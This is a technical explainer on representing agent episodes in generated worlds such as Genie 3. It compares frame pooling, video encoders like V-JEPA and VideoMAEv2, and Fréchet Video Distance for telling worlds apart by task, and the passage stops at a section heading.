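# Representing agent episodes in generated worlds: frames, video, trajectories, text and rewards

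## What an episode in a generated world contains

A generated world is an interactive environment that a generative model produces while someone is using it. The user presses a key, the model returns the next picture, and this continues for as long as the model can keep the scene coherent. No designer draws the scenery or programs the objects beforehand. People explore these worlds for pleasure, and researchers use them to train agents, which are programs that choose actions to pursue a goal.

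World models are appealing for training agents because they can generate a new environment from each text prompt, whereas a game studio makes one game at a time. The developers of Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind, hope to train agents in "an unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments, according to the abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*.

Anyone who trains an agent in ten thousand generated worlds wants to know whether those worlds contain ten thousand different tasks or one task that looks different each time, and nobody can play them all to find out. A practical method is to represent each world as a list of numbers and measure the distances between the lists. The numbers usually come from images. But what an agent learns depends on what its actions do and which of them earn reward, and two worlds can differ in both while looking alike in every frame. Worlds can also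 be represented by encodings of whole videos, action codes, trajectory embeddings, records of where agents go, text descriptions, or the reward function itself. Most of these representations start from the record of an episode.

### SIMA 2 in Genie 3

Genie 3 takes a text description or a starting image and generates a 3D scene that a user steers by keyboard and mouse. It runs at 720p and 24 frames per second and stays consistent for minutes. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a successor with native audio and more advanced physics, and *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced its release to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan in November 2026. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) gives a detailed account of an agent training in generated worlds, but that experiment used Genie 3.

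SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini, Google's large language model, fine-tuned on recorded gameplay to output keystrokes and mouse movements as well as text. Like a human player, it receives a stream of frames and an instruction in plain language. It gets no coordinates, inventory list or other data from the game's internal state. It can press 96 keys, click, and move the mouse in small steps.

In each round of training, Genie 3 generates a world, such as a street with a candy store, and the agent receives an instruction, such as finding a lollipop in the store. As the agent acts, Genie 3 generates the resulting frames, which form a video of the attempt. A separate Gemini model, the judge model, scores the video from 0 to 100 using a rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly it went about it. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The team had adjusted the rubric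 on a small sample so that the scores would agree with people's choices between pairs of attempts. The attempts and scores go into a dataset, the agent trains on it, and the next round starts with the improved agent. In the fullest version of the setup, another Gemini model proposes instructions that the agent can probably carry out from where it stands, and it can target skills the agent lacks.

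In the Genie 3 experiment, the team used urban worlds for training and natural ones for testing. Most of the tasks involved navigation. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. The improved agent also beat the original on most of the held-out tasks in natural worlds, such as walking to a red mushroom.

The team calls this a preliminary example, which seems right because the tasks are narrow and the gains are only as meaningful as the judge's scores. The held-out test also changes the setting from city to countryside, replaces a lollipop with a mushroom, and uses a new layout, all at once. An agent that improves despite all these changes has learned something general, but the result doesn't show which changes it can now handle and which it didn't need to handle.

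The same loop worked in ASKA, a commercial Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. By the judge's scoring, the agent at first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks and ended with a score above 50 on every one. So the loop does not depend on a generated world, or on the world supplying a goal. Elsewhere the team could measure success more directly. In research simulators it checked the program's variables, for example to see whether a cube had been lifted, and in commercial games it wrote checks for particular text on the screen. Genie 3 does not score the agent. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* quotes Google as saying, "Genie 3 is not aware of the agent's goal." The model simulates what follows from the agent's actions, and the task comes from the instruction and the judge. Two training runs could therefore use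 an identical candy store and teach the agent to find the lollipop in one and to leave by the back door in the other.

### The vocabulary

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, has standard terms for all of this.

The *state* of a world is everything about it at a given moment that affects what can happen next. An ordinary game stores the state in memory as positions, inventories and timers. Genie 3 has no such readable table. Whatever serves as the state is somewhere inside the network and its recent output. The model retains up to a minute of that output, according to TechRepublic, and this memory lets an agent turn round and find the same street. An *observation* is what the agent receives, here a frame. It may show only part of the state, since the lollipop can be behind the counter.

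An *action* is something the agent can do at one step. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state, or the probabilities of possible next states, from the current state and action. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step, and training aims to maximize the total, in which later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. SIMA 2's score covers a whole attempt, so it is equivalent to a single reward at the end.

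A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action given the history so far. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the history as all past observations, actions and rewards, together with the goal or instruction if there is one. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of one episode's observations, actions and, if recorded, rewards. A *rollout* is one run of an agent or of a fixed script of actions, and it produces one trajectory.

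An *embedding* is a list of numbers that stands for an item, made so that similar items lie close together. The items can be frames, trajectories or whole worlds. The *distance* between two embeddings x and y is most often the ordinary straight-line one,

d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …),

so that (1, 2) and (4, 6) lie 5 apart. Cosine distance, a common alternative, is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists and ignores how long they are. Either way, if two different worlds come out at distance zero, the embedding has lost whatever distinguishes them. Single distances mean little by themselves. The useful question is whether one pair lies closer together than another.

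### Five corridors

Worlds can differ in appearance (the observation that a given state produces), in dynamics (the same key may do something else), and in reward. A generative model can get the appearance right and the dynamics wrong. Wang and colleagues stress that a convincing video of the future does not show that the model has captured what a robot's actions do. They reserve the word "controllable" for models that also predict how interventions change the scene.

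A toy example shows the three differences separately. Three cells, L, M and R, lie in a row from left to right. The agent starts in M and has two actions, "left" and "right". Walls close off both ends, so an agent in R that tries to move right stays in R. Each frame shows which cell the agent is in but not where the reward is. Five worlds share this setup.

| World | Textures | Pressing "right" moves the agent | Reward for each step | Pressing "right" twice from M |
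|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | forest | right | 1 if the step ends in R | cells R, R; rewards 1, 1 |
| B | forest | right | 1 if the step ends in L | cells R, R; rewards 0, 0 |
| C | desert | right | 1 if the step ends in R | cells R, R; rewards 1, 1 |
| D | forest | left (controls swapped) | 1 if the step ends in R | cells L, L; rewards 0, 0 |
| E | forest | right | as in A, plus a shaping term | cells R, R; rewards 1.8, 0.8 |

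Rewards in world E depend on a value given to each cell, which is 0 for L, 1 for M and 2 for R. Each step in E earns what it would earn in A, plus the discount factor, 0.9, times the value of the cell where it ends, minus the value of the cell where it began. Moving from M to R thus earns 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 1.8, and pushing against the wall in R earns 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = 0.8.

E's rewards look quite different from A's, but they encourage the same behavior. In an endless episode, an agent that always presses "right" collects a discounted total of 10 in A and 9 in E, and one that always presses "left" collects 0 in A and −1 in E. Every policy's total is exactly 1 lower in E, the value of the starting cell, so the best policy in A is still the best in E. This kind of change is called potential shaping, and designers use it to give an agent hints during the episode.

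### What the agent and the world each put into a trajectory

How likely is a particular trajectory? Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, write its probability as a product in which the agent and the world take turns. For a given task,

P(τ) = p(o₀) × π(a₀ | h₀) × E(o₁ | h₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | h₁) × E(o₂ | h₁, a₁) × …

Here τ is the trajectory, p(o₀) is the probability of the first observation, and hₜ is the history up to step t. The π factors are the policy's probabilities for the recorded actions. The E factors are the world's probabilities for the observations that followed, which describe its dynamics as seen through the frames.

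If an agent presses "right" with probability 0.8 at every step, whatever it sees, the chance in world A of a video that shows M, then R, then R again is 0.8 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64. Each 1 is the chance that pressing "right" leads to the next frame. In world D the same video requires two presses of "left", so its chance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But with a different agent in D, one that presses "left" with probability 0.8, the chance is 0.64 again. Every video is exactly as likely with this agent in D as with the first agent in A, so no one could distinguish the two cases without a record of the keys pressed, however much video they had. A trajectory depends on both the agent and the world, and video alone does not show what each contributed.

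Fujikawa and colleagues use the formula to compare agents. If two agents act in the same world, the E factors cancel from the ratio of their episode probabilities, leaving only the action probabilities. The agent's choices can strongly affect an episode even when the task and outcome are the same. Fujikawa and colleagues ran eleven language models on one task in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. All of them succeeded, some by a short route and others by longer ones.

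Two worlds can be compared by running the same agent in both. For any trajectory that can occur in both worlds, the π factors cancel in the ratio, leaving only the difference in starting observation and dynamics. The agent's choices still determine which transitions are recorded. An agent that only presses "left" in world A will never produce the step that earns a reward, so the comparison depends heavily on the probe policy, the policy whose rollouts are used to make it.

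A more serious problem is that the formula gets the similarities between the corridors backwards when the observations are raw frames. By this measure, A and C are maximally different, because no forest frame ever occurs in C and so the two worlds share no trajectories. A and B produce identical frames and actions under any agent that does not react to reward, because the reward function does not appear in the product. The reward function affects the record only if the record includes the rewards or the agent has trained in the world it is running in. In the second case, A's agent heads for R and B's agent heads for L.

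### Which corridors belong together

If the purpose is to identify the task in each world, A, C and E belong together, because the same behavior is best in all three, and B belongs far from them. A good representation then makes the distances d(A, C) and d(A, E) much smaller than d(A, B). For other purposes, even A and C might belong apart. A developer testing an agent's robustness has good reason to count differences in texture, because an agent that has only seen forest may well do badly in the desert.

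How close World D is to World A depends on the purpose of the comparison. They have the same reward function, which rewards the agent for being in R, so someone cataloguing the tasks in a collection of worlds would group them together. But an agent that has trained in A and moves to D without further training will press "right", arrive in L and receive no reward from then on. A and D are therefore far apart for a developer who wants to know where that agent will still work, and for anyone checking whether a world model obeys its controls.

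The choice of what to record can determine which worlds appear the same, even if nobody intended it to. If we train an agent in each world and record the cells it visits, the records for A and D are identical, since both agents go to R and stay there. If we record the keys it presses instead, D matches B, because the best policy in both is to press "left" forever.

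## Averaging the embeddings of single frames

Every generated world produces frames, whereas the keys pressed and the rewards may be missing, and good image models are easy to get. A natural first attempt at representing an episode is therefore to embed some of its frames one at a time and average the embeddings. This is usually called frame pooling.

### The method

Take a rollout and pick T frames at even intervals. Feed each one to an image model, which returns an embedding. CLIP and SigLIP, two popular choices, learned from captioned images: their training pulls the embedding of a picture towards that of its own caption and away from the others. DINOv2 learned from pictures alone. Average the embeddings coordinate by coordinate,

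z̄ = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_T) / T,

and compare two rollouts by the cosine distance between their averages. To compare whole worlds, average over several rollouts in each.

Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, average the embeddings of eight frames per clip and call the method surprisingly effective. Eight is a sensible number, since El Assadi, Solomatin and colleagues (2026), in *MVEB*, found that video embedding models in general had a 44% relative gain from one frame to eight and gained little beyond 32. The largest Perception Encoder model correctly named the activity in 76.9% of clips from Kinetics-400, a standard collection of short videos, without training on its labels. InternVideo2, which processes the frames together, scored 73.1%. InternVideo2 did better at finding ActivityNet videos from a description, with 60.4% against 54.7%. The Perception Encoder model was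 nearly twice as large and used sharper images, so these results show that averaging can compete with processing frames together, but they don't isolate its effect.

The tests are part of the reason. *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues, 2025) used one model to describe the frames of videos from twelve popular datasets and another to reduce the descriptions to particular kinds of content, such as a list of visible objects. For many videos the objects alone were enough to predict the right label, since someone in a room with a piano, for example, is probably playing it.

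An average of frame embeddings best preserves setting, objects and visual style, because they persist across frames. A snowy street that fills every frame dominates the average. A lollipop that appears in one of eight frames contributes to only an eighth of it.

The corridors show how this affects a comparison of tasks. Suppose that an image model gives each frame a 1 for its texture, a 1 for the agent's cell and 0 for everything else, and that an agent trained in each world takes two steps from M. The agents in A and E both produce the frames M, R, R in a forest, so their distance is 0, as it should be. B's agent produces M, L, L in a forest, and C's produces M, R, R in a desert. The cosine distance from A is 0.29 for B and 0.64 for C, so B appears closer to A than C does, although B's task is the opposite of A's and C's is the same. Under a fixed script of actions, the distance between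 A and B falls to 0.

### Why the order of the frames disappears

Frame pooling also loses something that the frames, taken in sequence, do contain. Let σ be any reordering of the numbers 1 to T. The average of the reordered frames is

(z_σ(1) + z_σ(2) + … + z_σ(T)) / T.

This sum has the same terms as before, each appearing once. The order of the terms does not affect a sum, so the average is z̄ for every reordering.

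The proof assumes only that the image model embeds each frame separately, so a better image model, more frames or a network applied to the average afterwards can't fix the defect. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) describes a video classifier that uses this defect deliberately, with one branch that averages over single frames so that it can pick up only static cues.

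In the corridor, one agent visits M, R, M, L, M and another visits M, L, M, R, M. If the embeddings are (1, 0, 0) for L, (0, 1, 0) for M and (0, 0, 1) for R, both averages are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), so the distance between them is 0.

Suppose R now contains a key and L a locked door, and an agent is rewarded for fetching the key, opening the door and returning to M. The agent has to visit R first, so only the first loop earns the reward. In another world, with the key and the door swapped, only the second loop does. Agents that master these two worlds learn opposite routes, but frame pooling puts the worlds at distance 0.

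This example depends on frames that show only the agent's cell. In most games, a frame also shows some of what has already happened, such as a key missing from the floor or a door standing open. The successful run therefore contains frames that the failed run lacks, and the averages differ. Averaging loses less information about order when more of the past remains visible.

### Averaging the changes instead

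A tempting repair is to subtract each embedding from the next one, so that the numbers describe changes, and then average those. But when the differences are added up, almost everything cancels:

(z₂ − z₁) + (z₃ − z₂) + … + (z_T − z_{T−1}) = z_T − z₁.

When the changes between consecutive frames are summed, every frame except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so the average change is the last frame minus the first, divided by T − 1. This average can distinguish opening a door from closing it, but not the two loops through the corridor, which both start and end in M. It is zero for both loops, as it is for a video in which nothing happens.

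### Playing a clip backwards

The second loop is the first one played backwards. More generally, embedding a clip and its reverse tests whether the embedding depends on frame order. Both versions contain the same frames, so any difference between their embeddings must come from the order.

*RESUME* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 200 clips to motivate a video model that updates a running state from frame to frame. It took frame embeddings from two existing image encoders, SigLIP and the one inside Qwen2.5-VL, and summarized them with three kinds of training-free probe. Each probe scores a clip against a set of candidate answers by cosine similarity and picks the highest-scoring one. The table shows the share of clips for which reversal changed the pick, and how much reversal changed the clips' scores against a fixed set of random vectors.

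| Probe | Pick changed, 8 frames | Pick changed, 16 frames | Score shift, SigLIP, 16 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames: mean, first and last | 0 | 0 | 0.0000 |
| Differences: mean, spread and largest size | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.912 |
| Differences weighted by position (1, 2, 3, …) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.554 |
| Differences with shrinking weights (0.8, 0.64, …) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.430 |

The shifts for Qwen2.5-VL were nearly the same. The zeros in the top row are exact and follow from the proof above. The probe in that row includes the first and last frames, but its score averages over its parts, so swapping those two frames changes nothing. Reversal can affect the probe in the second row only through the difference between the end frames, because it doesn't change the spread or the largest size.

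Zhang and colleagues conclude that order is a separate kind of information, which symmetric averages throw away and which the frame embeddings still hold. That is right, but the rates give a weaker picture of it than they seem to. At 16 frames, the probe with shrinking weights changed its pick on only about eight more clips than the one that responds through the end frames. And the probe weighted by position contains less order than its name suggests. Multiply the first difference by 1, the second by 2 and so on, and the sum simplifies to

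T × (z_T − z̄),

the last frame minus the average, times the number of frames. Shuffle all the frames but the last and it stays the same. It gives identical results for the two corridor loops. Shrinking weights do separate them: the total has 0.16 for R and 0.10 for L in one loop, and the reverse in the other.

A changed pick may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the text embeddings of "A, and then B" and "B, and then A" had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99. Matching against text could therefore hardly distinguish the right order from the wrong one, and they did not use it to measure whether the order was correct. They could measure accuracy on questions about static content. Replacing the frame average with differences adds some information about order but loses information about the objects. On the static questions, the frame average got 68.5% right, while the probes built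 from differences got between 19.5% and 29%, against 20% for a random probe.

Reversed video can look unnatural, as when milk rises back into a jug. In *Chirality in Action*, Bagad and Zisserman (2025) avoid this by using real recordings of opposite actions, such as folding and unfolding, and training a linear classifier to separate each pair. With DINOv2 features, averaging the frame embeddings did noticeably worse than concatenating them in order. A single frame from the start or end of the clip was a decent baseline, since it often shows whether the object is folded, but using all the frames did much better. However, concatenating 16 embeddings produces a vector 16 times as long as their average, and the same event one second later appears in different coordinates.

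A model that receives the frames together can use their order, but may barely do so. In *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*, Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026) applied the reversal test to Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a strong model of this kind, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between a clip and its reversed copy.

### Searching simulated worlds with CLIP

In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) used embeddings of single frames to guide a large search through simulated worlds. Their system, ASAL, explores artificial life simulations, in which flocks, particles or grids of cells follow simple rules and sometimes behave in lifelike ways. Each setting of the rules defines a world. ASAL runs each world, renders its state as an image and embeds the image, usually with CLIP.

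ASAL searches for a world that matches a description by comparing the embedding of the world's final image with that of the text. It maps the variety of possible worlds by collecting those whose image embeddings are far from their nearest neighbors. Both searches can use a single image per world, in which case two worlds that reach similar images by different processes get similar embeddings.

ASAL can also use the sequence. A researcher can give a list of descriptions for successive moments, and a search for "one cell" followed by "two cells" turned up a rule under which cells copy themselves. To look for worlds that keep producing something new, ASAL compares each image with the most similar earlier one,

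max over T′ < T of ⟨z_T, z_T′⟩,

and averages this over the run, where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, a measure of similarity. A low result means that the world rarely returns to anything like its past. No averaging of embeddings takes place, so the score can depend on order, although the two corridor loops would still tie: each reaches a new cell twice and returns to M twice.

Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 rule sets in the family that includes Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life, the best-known of these, came in the top 5%. This is reassuring, but it is a loose check because about 13,000 rule sets make the top 5%. Among simulated flocks, ASAL rediscovered ordinary flocking and also found groups that snake or circle. When the team swapped image models, CLIP gave slightly more humanlike variety than DINOv2, judged by eye, and both did clearly better than raw pixels. None of these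 worlds contains an outside agent or a reward, so the results are evidence about visible variety but don't show whether such embeddings would sort worlds by task.

Kumar and colleagues suggested moving to models that process video. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) does this only for choosing targets. It adds Gemma-3, a model that takes video and text, to propose the next target from a video of the current world. CLIP still scores the match one image at a time, which the paper lists as a limitation. The world has to match only the newest target in one version of the system, and the whole list of targets in sequence in the other. Over nine starting prompts, using only the newest target gave slightly more novelty within each run (0.052 against 0.049 on a score like ASAL's), while using the whole list gave stages that followed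 from one another more coherently. Gemma-3's own tendencies also shaped the targets. For example, it proposed pulsating bioluminescence for a world that had evolved to look like a pepperoni pizza.

### When pooled frames are enough

Frame pooling suits questions about appearance. A developer can use it directly to check whether a thousand training worlds cover forests, deserts and cities. For that purpose, the large distance between corridors A and C is correct.

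The average embedding can also stand in for the task when each kind of scenery always comes with the same task, for example when every candy store comes with a search for sweets and every meadow with a walk to a mushroom. Someone has to check separately that this holds, because it can't be seen from the averages.

Simpler systems are also enough for simple events. *Understanding the Performance Plateau in Text-to-Video Retrieval* (Pegia, Stefanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 systems that find videos from captions. Those that encode the video and the caption separately did better on short, simple captions, while those that use attention to relate parts of the input did better on captions with several steps. Many of the simpler systems do more than average frames, so this result supports averaging only indirectly.

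When success leaves a visible result, such as a lifted cube or an open door, frames can show it without any information about their order. The last frame alone may then work better than the average, which dilutes the result with the earlier frames.

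## Video encoders and their sensitivity to order and motion

Frame pooling loses the order of events because the image model embeds every frame on its own. A video encoder processes many frames together. It usually cuts the clip into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture for a frame or two, and computes an embedding, called a token, for each block. Every token includes information about its position in space and time, and attention layers update it using all the other tokens. Playing the clip backwards therefore changes the tokens as well as their sequence, so the proof about averages no longer applies. Averaging the tokens still gives one vector per clip, but that vector can depend on the order of events.

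How strongly it does so depends mostly on how the encoder learned.

### What the training objectives preserve

VideoMAEv2, an open-source encoder, learns by filling in gaps. Training hides most of the blocks and asks the network to reconstruct their pixels, so the loss is roughly

|g(f(visible blocks)) − hidden pixels|²,

where f is the encoder and g is a decoder that turns tokens back into pictures. Every pixel counts, so the encoder has to keep texture, lighting and background along with whatever moves.

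V-JEPA 2, from Meta, also hides blocks but predicts their embeddings instead of their pixels:

|p(f(visible blocks)) − f̄(hidden blocks)|.

Here p is a small predictor, and f̄, a slowly updated copy of the encoder f, takes the whole clip as input and produces the targets. If f produced its own targets, it could bring the loss to zero by giving every block the same embedding. The encoder can leave details that are hard to predict, such as the exact pattern of leaves in the wind, out of the targets. The targets then mostly contain information that the visible blocks help to predict, such as where objects are and how they move. V-JEPA 2.1, a 2026 revision, uses the same principle.

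Google trained VideoPrism partly to predict masked content and partly to match videos to text, much as CLIP matches images to text. Matching trains the encoder to keep information that distinguishes one caption from another, so a caption like "a person at a fridge" doesn't train it to record whether the door was opening or closing.

Qwen3-VL-Embedding starts as a multimodal language model, which takes images, video and text as input and produces text. Further training, again on matching pairs, turns it into an embedding model. Most of its performance as an embedding model comes from this training. El Assadi and colleagues found that e5-omni-7B, an embedding model built in this way, averaged 55.0 on their benchmark, while the language model it was built from averaged 12.8.

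### Clips and their reversals

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compared how much V-JEPA, VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism respond when a clip runs backwards. Each encoder had about 300 million parameters and received no further training. The clips came from Something-Something v2 (SSv2), in which people handle everyday objects and many of the 174 actions differ only in direction, such as pushing something left or right. The test was repeated on EGTEA Gaze+, a set of kitchen videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint.

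The table gives the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a clip and its reversal, where lower means more sensitive to direction. The last two columns come from a different test on the kitchen videos, of distinguishing opposite actions on the same object, such as opening and closing a fridge. Chance accuracy on that test is 50%.

| Encoder | Reversal similarity, SSv2 | Reversal similarity, kitchen | Opposite actions, nearest neighbors | Opposite actions, linear classifier |
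|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 1 | 0.391 | 0.367 | 61.9% | 67.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.408 | 0.366 | 60.0% | 66.0% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.578 | 0.482 | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 0.624 | 0.565 | 47.7% | 56.8% |
| VideoPrism | 0.848 | 0.851 | 57.2% | 60.7% |

The V-JEPA models are the most sensitive on both datasets, and their response to reversal is sensible. Alrasheed and colleagues trained a small classifier on each encoder's output and examined the kitchen clips where reversal changed the classifier's answer. The new answer was the opposite action 77% of the time with V-JEPA 2, 61% with VideoMAEv2 and 43% with VideoPrism.

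More data doesn't seem to explain the result. V-JEPA 1 was trained on about 2 million clips and V-JEPA 2 on 22 million, yet their reversal similarities are almost equal. V-JEPA 2.1, the newest of the three, is the most accurate at naming actions but the least sensitive to direction. Alrasheed and colleagues credit the training objective, and suggest that V-JEPA has to predict later parts of a clip from earlier ones. They didn't test that explanation, and the released models also differ in resolution, clip length and training videos.

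### One vector per clip

Alrasheed and colleagues computed these similarities token by token, but comparing worlds usually requires one vector per clip. The similarities are hard to apply there because averaging the tokens into one vector can completely change the result.

An encoder that gives each frame one token and ignores order might encode frame M as (1, 0) and frame R as (0, 1). Reversing the clip M, R, R gives R, R, M. Compared position by position, the two clips' tokens have cosine similarities of 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.33. By this measure the encoder looks more sensitive to order than V-JEPA 2. But both clips have the same average token, so their pooled similarity is 1. The per-token similarity is also 1 if we instead match each token with the token for the same frame in the reversed clip. Alrasheed and colleagues describe their measure only as "per token", so it is unclear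 which matching they used.

Averaging can also magnify a small change. Suppose reversal turns the tokens (10, 1) and (−10, 1) into (10, −1) and (−10, −1). Each token has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its original, but the averages, (0, 1) and (0, −1), point in opposite directions.

VideoPrism's embeddings also all lie close together. The similarity between a clip and pure noise stays above 0.77, so 0.848 for a reversed clip is a larger change than it looks. High similarity also doesn't mean that useful information has survived. When Alrasheed and colleagues blanked out half the blocks of a clip, VideoPrism's embeddings kept a similarity above 0.98 to the originals, but accuracy at naming the action fell to 2.7%. Accuracy with V-JEPA 2.1's embeddings was 46.1%, even though they moved further from the originals.

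The opposite-actions test is better evidence for comparing worlds, since it apparently used one averaged vector per clip. The nearest-neighbor column is the most relevant because it depends only on distances. V-JEPA still leads, but its 59% to 62% is not far above chance. VideoPrism beats VideoMAEv2 here, though it trails in the per-token test. Even these scores may partly reflect appearance, since a clip of someone opening a fridge ends with an open fridge.

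A linear classifier did better than nearest neighbors with every encoder. It can learn which coordinates carry direction and ignore the rest, whereas an ordinary distance includes them all. The vectors therefore contain more information about direction than the distances between them reflect, and someone with labeled examples of matching and differing worlds could learn a better distance.

The 0.95 that Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh found for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B is for one vector per clip, so it can't be ranked against the per-token figures in the table.

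### Using the features for control

Alrasheed and colleagues also used the encoders in Meta-World, a simulation of a robot arm. They trained the same small network on top of each encoder to predict the next embeddings from the current ones and the arm's actions. A planner then searched for actions that would open a drawer or close a door.

The encoders were trained on real footage, but their representations of rendered scenes still let a linear readout locate the object with an average error of 10 to 21 mm, compared with 84 mm from raw pixels. The planner succeeded in 59 of 60 episodes with V-JEPA 2.1, 58 with V-JEPA 2, 21 with VideoMAEv2 and 19 with VideoPrism. On a window-opening task that the prediction network had not been trained on, the planner kept about nine tenths of its success rate with the V-JEPA models, but succeeded in 0 of 40 attempts with VideoMAEv2 and 5 of 40 with VideoPrism.

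This is encouraging for embedding rollouts from generated worlds, because it shows that V-JEPA's features retain the positions and movements an agent needs. But the planner used the full grid of tokens and the prediction network received the actions, so the experiment doesn't show that averaged video embeddings place similar tasks together.

### A broad benchmark without agents

MVEB is the broadest test of video embeddings so far. El Assadi and colleagues chose its 23 tasks from a pool of 184 to cover different abilities with little repetition, and evaluated 33 models on it and its smaller variants. The tasks include finding the right label or caption, deciding whether two clips match, choosing the answer that fits a question, and clustering the embeddings.

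LCO-Embedding-Omni-7B, an adapted multimodal language model that also accepts sound, ranks first overall with a mean of 57.6. On the 19 tasks that need only video and text, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B leads with 60.9. No model leads in every category. V-JEPA 2 doesn't take text input, so it appears only on a list of nine video-only tasks. The benchmark doesn't yet include V-JEPA 2.1 or VideoMAE.

One could use this ranking to choose an encoder for generated worlds, but only with caution, because none of the tasks involves an agent's key presses or rewards. "Action" in these datasets means a category of human activity, such as making pancakes, and a label for an activity doesn't specify what a control does. SSv2, where direction matters a great deal, is in the pool but not among the 23 selected tasks.

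Some or all of the 44% gain from one frame to eight may come from seeing more objects and places, which could help even an encoder that ignores order. The benefit of extra frames ranged from large for recognizing breakfast preparations to almost nothing for some question-answering tasks. Detecting a brief event in a long rollout, such as picking up a key, may well require denser sampling.

Clustering seems the closest match to sorting worlds by task, and its scores are among the lowest. A standard algorithm is given the number of groups to form, and its groups are then scored from 0 to 100 on how well they agree with the labels. The best model scored 27.3, but that is an average over only two tasks, both with sound: grouping clips from the sitcom *Friends* by emotion and grouping musical performances by instrument. El Assadi and colleagues warn that the score also depends on how fine and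 how clean the labels are. The score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would group navigation tasks.

Anyone embedding rollouts from a world model with audio, such as Genie 4, has to decide whether to include the sound. In MVEB, adding the soundtrack raised scores by 1.6 points on average when annotators had used both sound and picture to make the labels, but lowered them by 4.6 points when annotators had used the picture alone.

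### Fréchet Video Distance

The methods above compare individual clips, but a world can produce many different rollouts. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) compares two collections of videos. Researchers mostly use it to judge video generators by measuring how far generated videos are from real ones, but it could equally compare rollouts from two worlds.

The method embeds every video and summarizes each collection by the mean μ of its embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how the coordinates vary together. Then

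FVD = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single coordinate, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Collections with means 2 and 5 and standard deviations 1 and 3 lie 3² + 2² = 13 apart. Anything about the two distributions beyond their means and covariances drops out.

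The standard encoder for FVD is I3D, a network trained to recognize the activities in Kinetics-400. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* that this choice favors good-looking frames over believable motion. They warped or blurred real videos, applying either the same distortion to every frame of a clip or a new one to each frame. The second method made the videos flicker but damaged individual frames about as much as the first. The flicker was easy to see, but it raised FVD by 16.8% on one set of human activities and by only 3.6% on a set of faces. With VideoMAEv2 as the encoder, the increase under warping was five times as large as with I3D.

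In an even harsher test, Ge and colleagues took clips from several generators, froze each on its first frame, and picked 2,048 of 16,384 frozen clips to minimize FVD. For DIGAN, a generator of time-lapse skies, the selected stills had a better FVD than the ordinary moving videos (116 versus 157). With VideoMAEv2 embeddings, the best stills scored worse than the moving videos (363 versus 175).

I3D misses so much because it could succeed on its training set without using motion. For example, a saxophone in the picture is enough to identify "playing saxophone". Ge and colleagues compared networks trained in different ways and concluded that learning without labels, as in VideoMAE, contributes most to the improvement. The data also matter, since a VideoMAEv2 fine-tuned on SSv2 was at least three times as sensitive to flicker as one fine-tuned on a larger version of Kinetics.

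Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, found where in the embeddings this difference lies. FVD equals the average squared distance that points have to travel if one rearranges the first bell-shaped distribution into the second as cheaply as possible. If T(x) is the destination of point x, the part of the journey along a direction w of length 1 contributes

FD(w) = average of (w · (x − T(x)))².

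FVD is the sum of the contributions from a full set of perpendicular directions, so one can ask how much of it comes from directions that represent appearance and how much from directions that represent flicker.

Lee and Kim recreated the two kinds of distortion on 2,048 clips. They derived ten appearance directions from the shift between real videos and identically distorted ones, and ten flicker directions from the further shift to flickering ones. With I3D and motion blur, 66% of the distance from the real videos to the flickering ones lay along the appearance directions and 27% along the flicker directions. With VideoMAEv2, the shares were 18% and 61%. The two groups of directions overlap somewhat, so their shares can't simply be added. I3D's embeddings do change when a video flickers, but the blur that both distorted versions share accounts for most of the distance.

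The contrast was weaker for videos from an actual generator, ModelScope. With I3D, 29% of the distance lay along the appearance directions found using blur and 15% along the flicker directions, while with VideoMAEv2 just under 10% lay along each. Most of the distance was in directions found with neither distortion.

Changing the encoder changes what FVD measures, so two worlds can be close under I3D and far apart under VideoMAEv2. Sensitivity to flicker also differs from sensitivity to the order of events. A generated world can be smooth and still have the agent visit the door before the key. VideoMAEv2 is very sensitive to flicker, yet it did worst at distinguishing opposite kitchen actions.

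### Embedding movement without the picture

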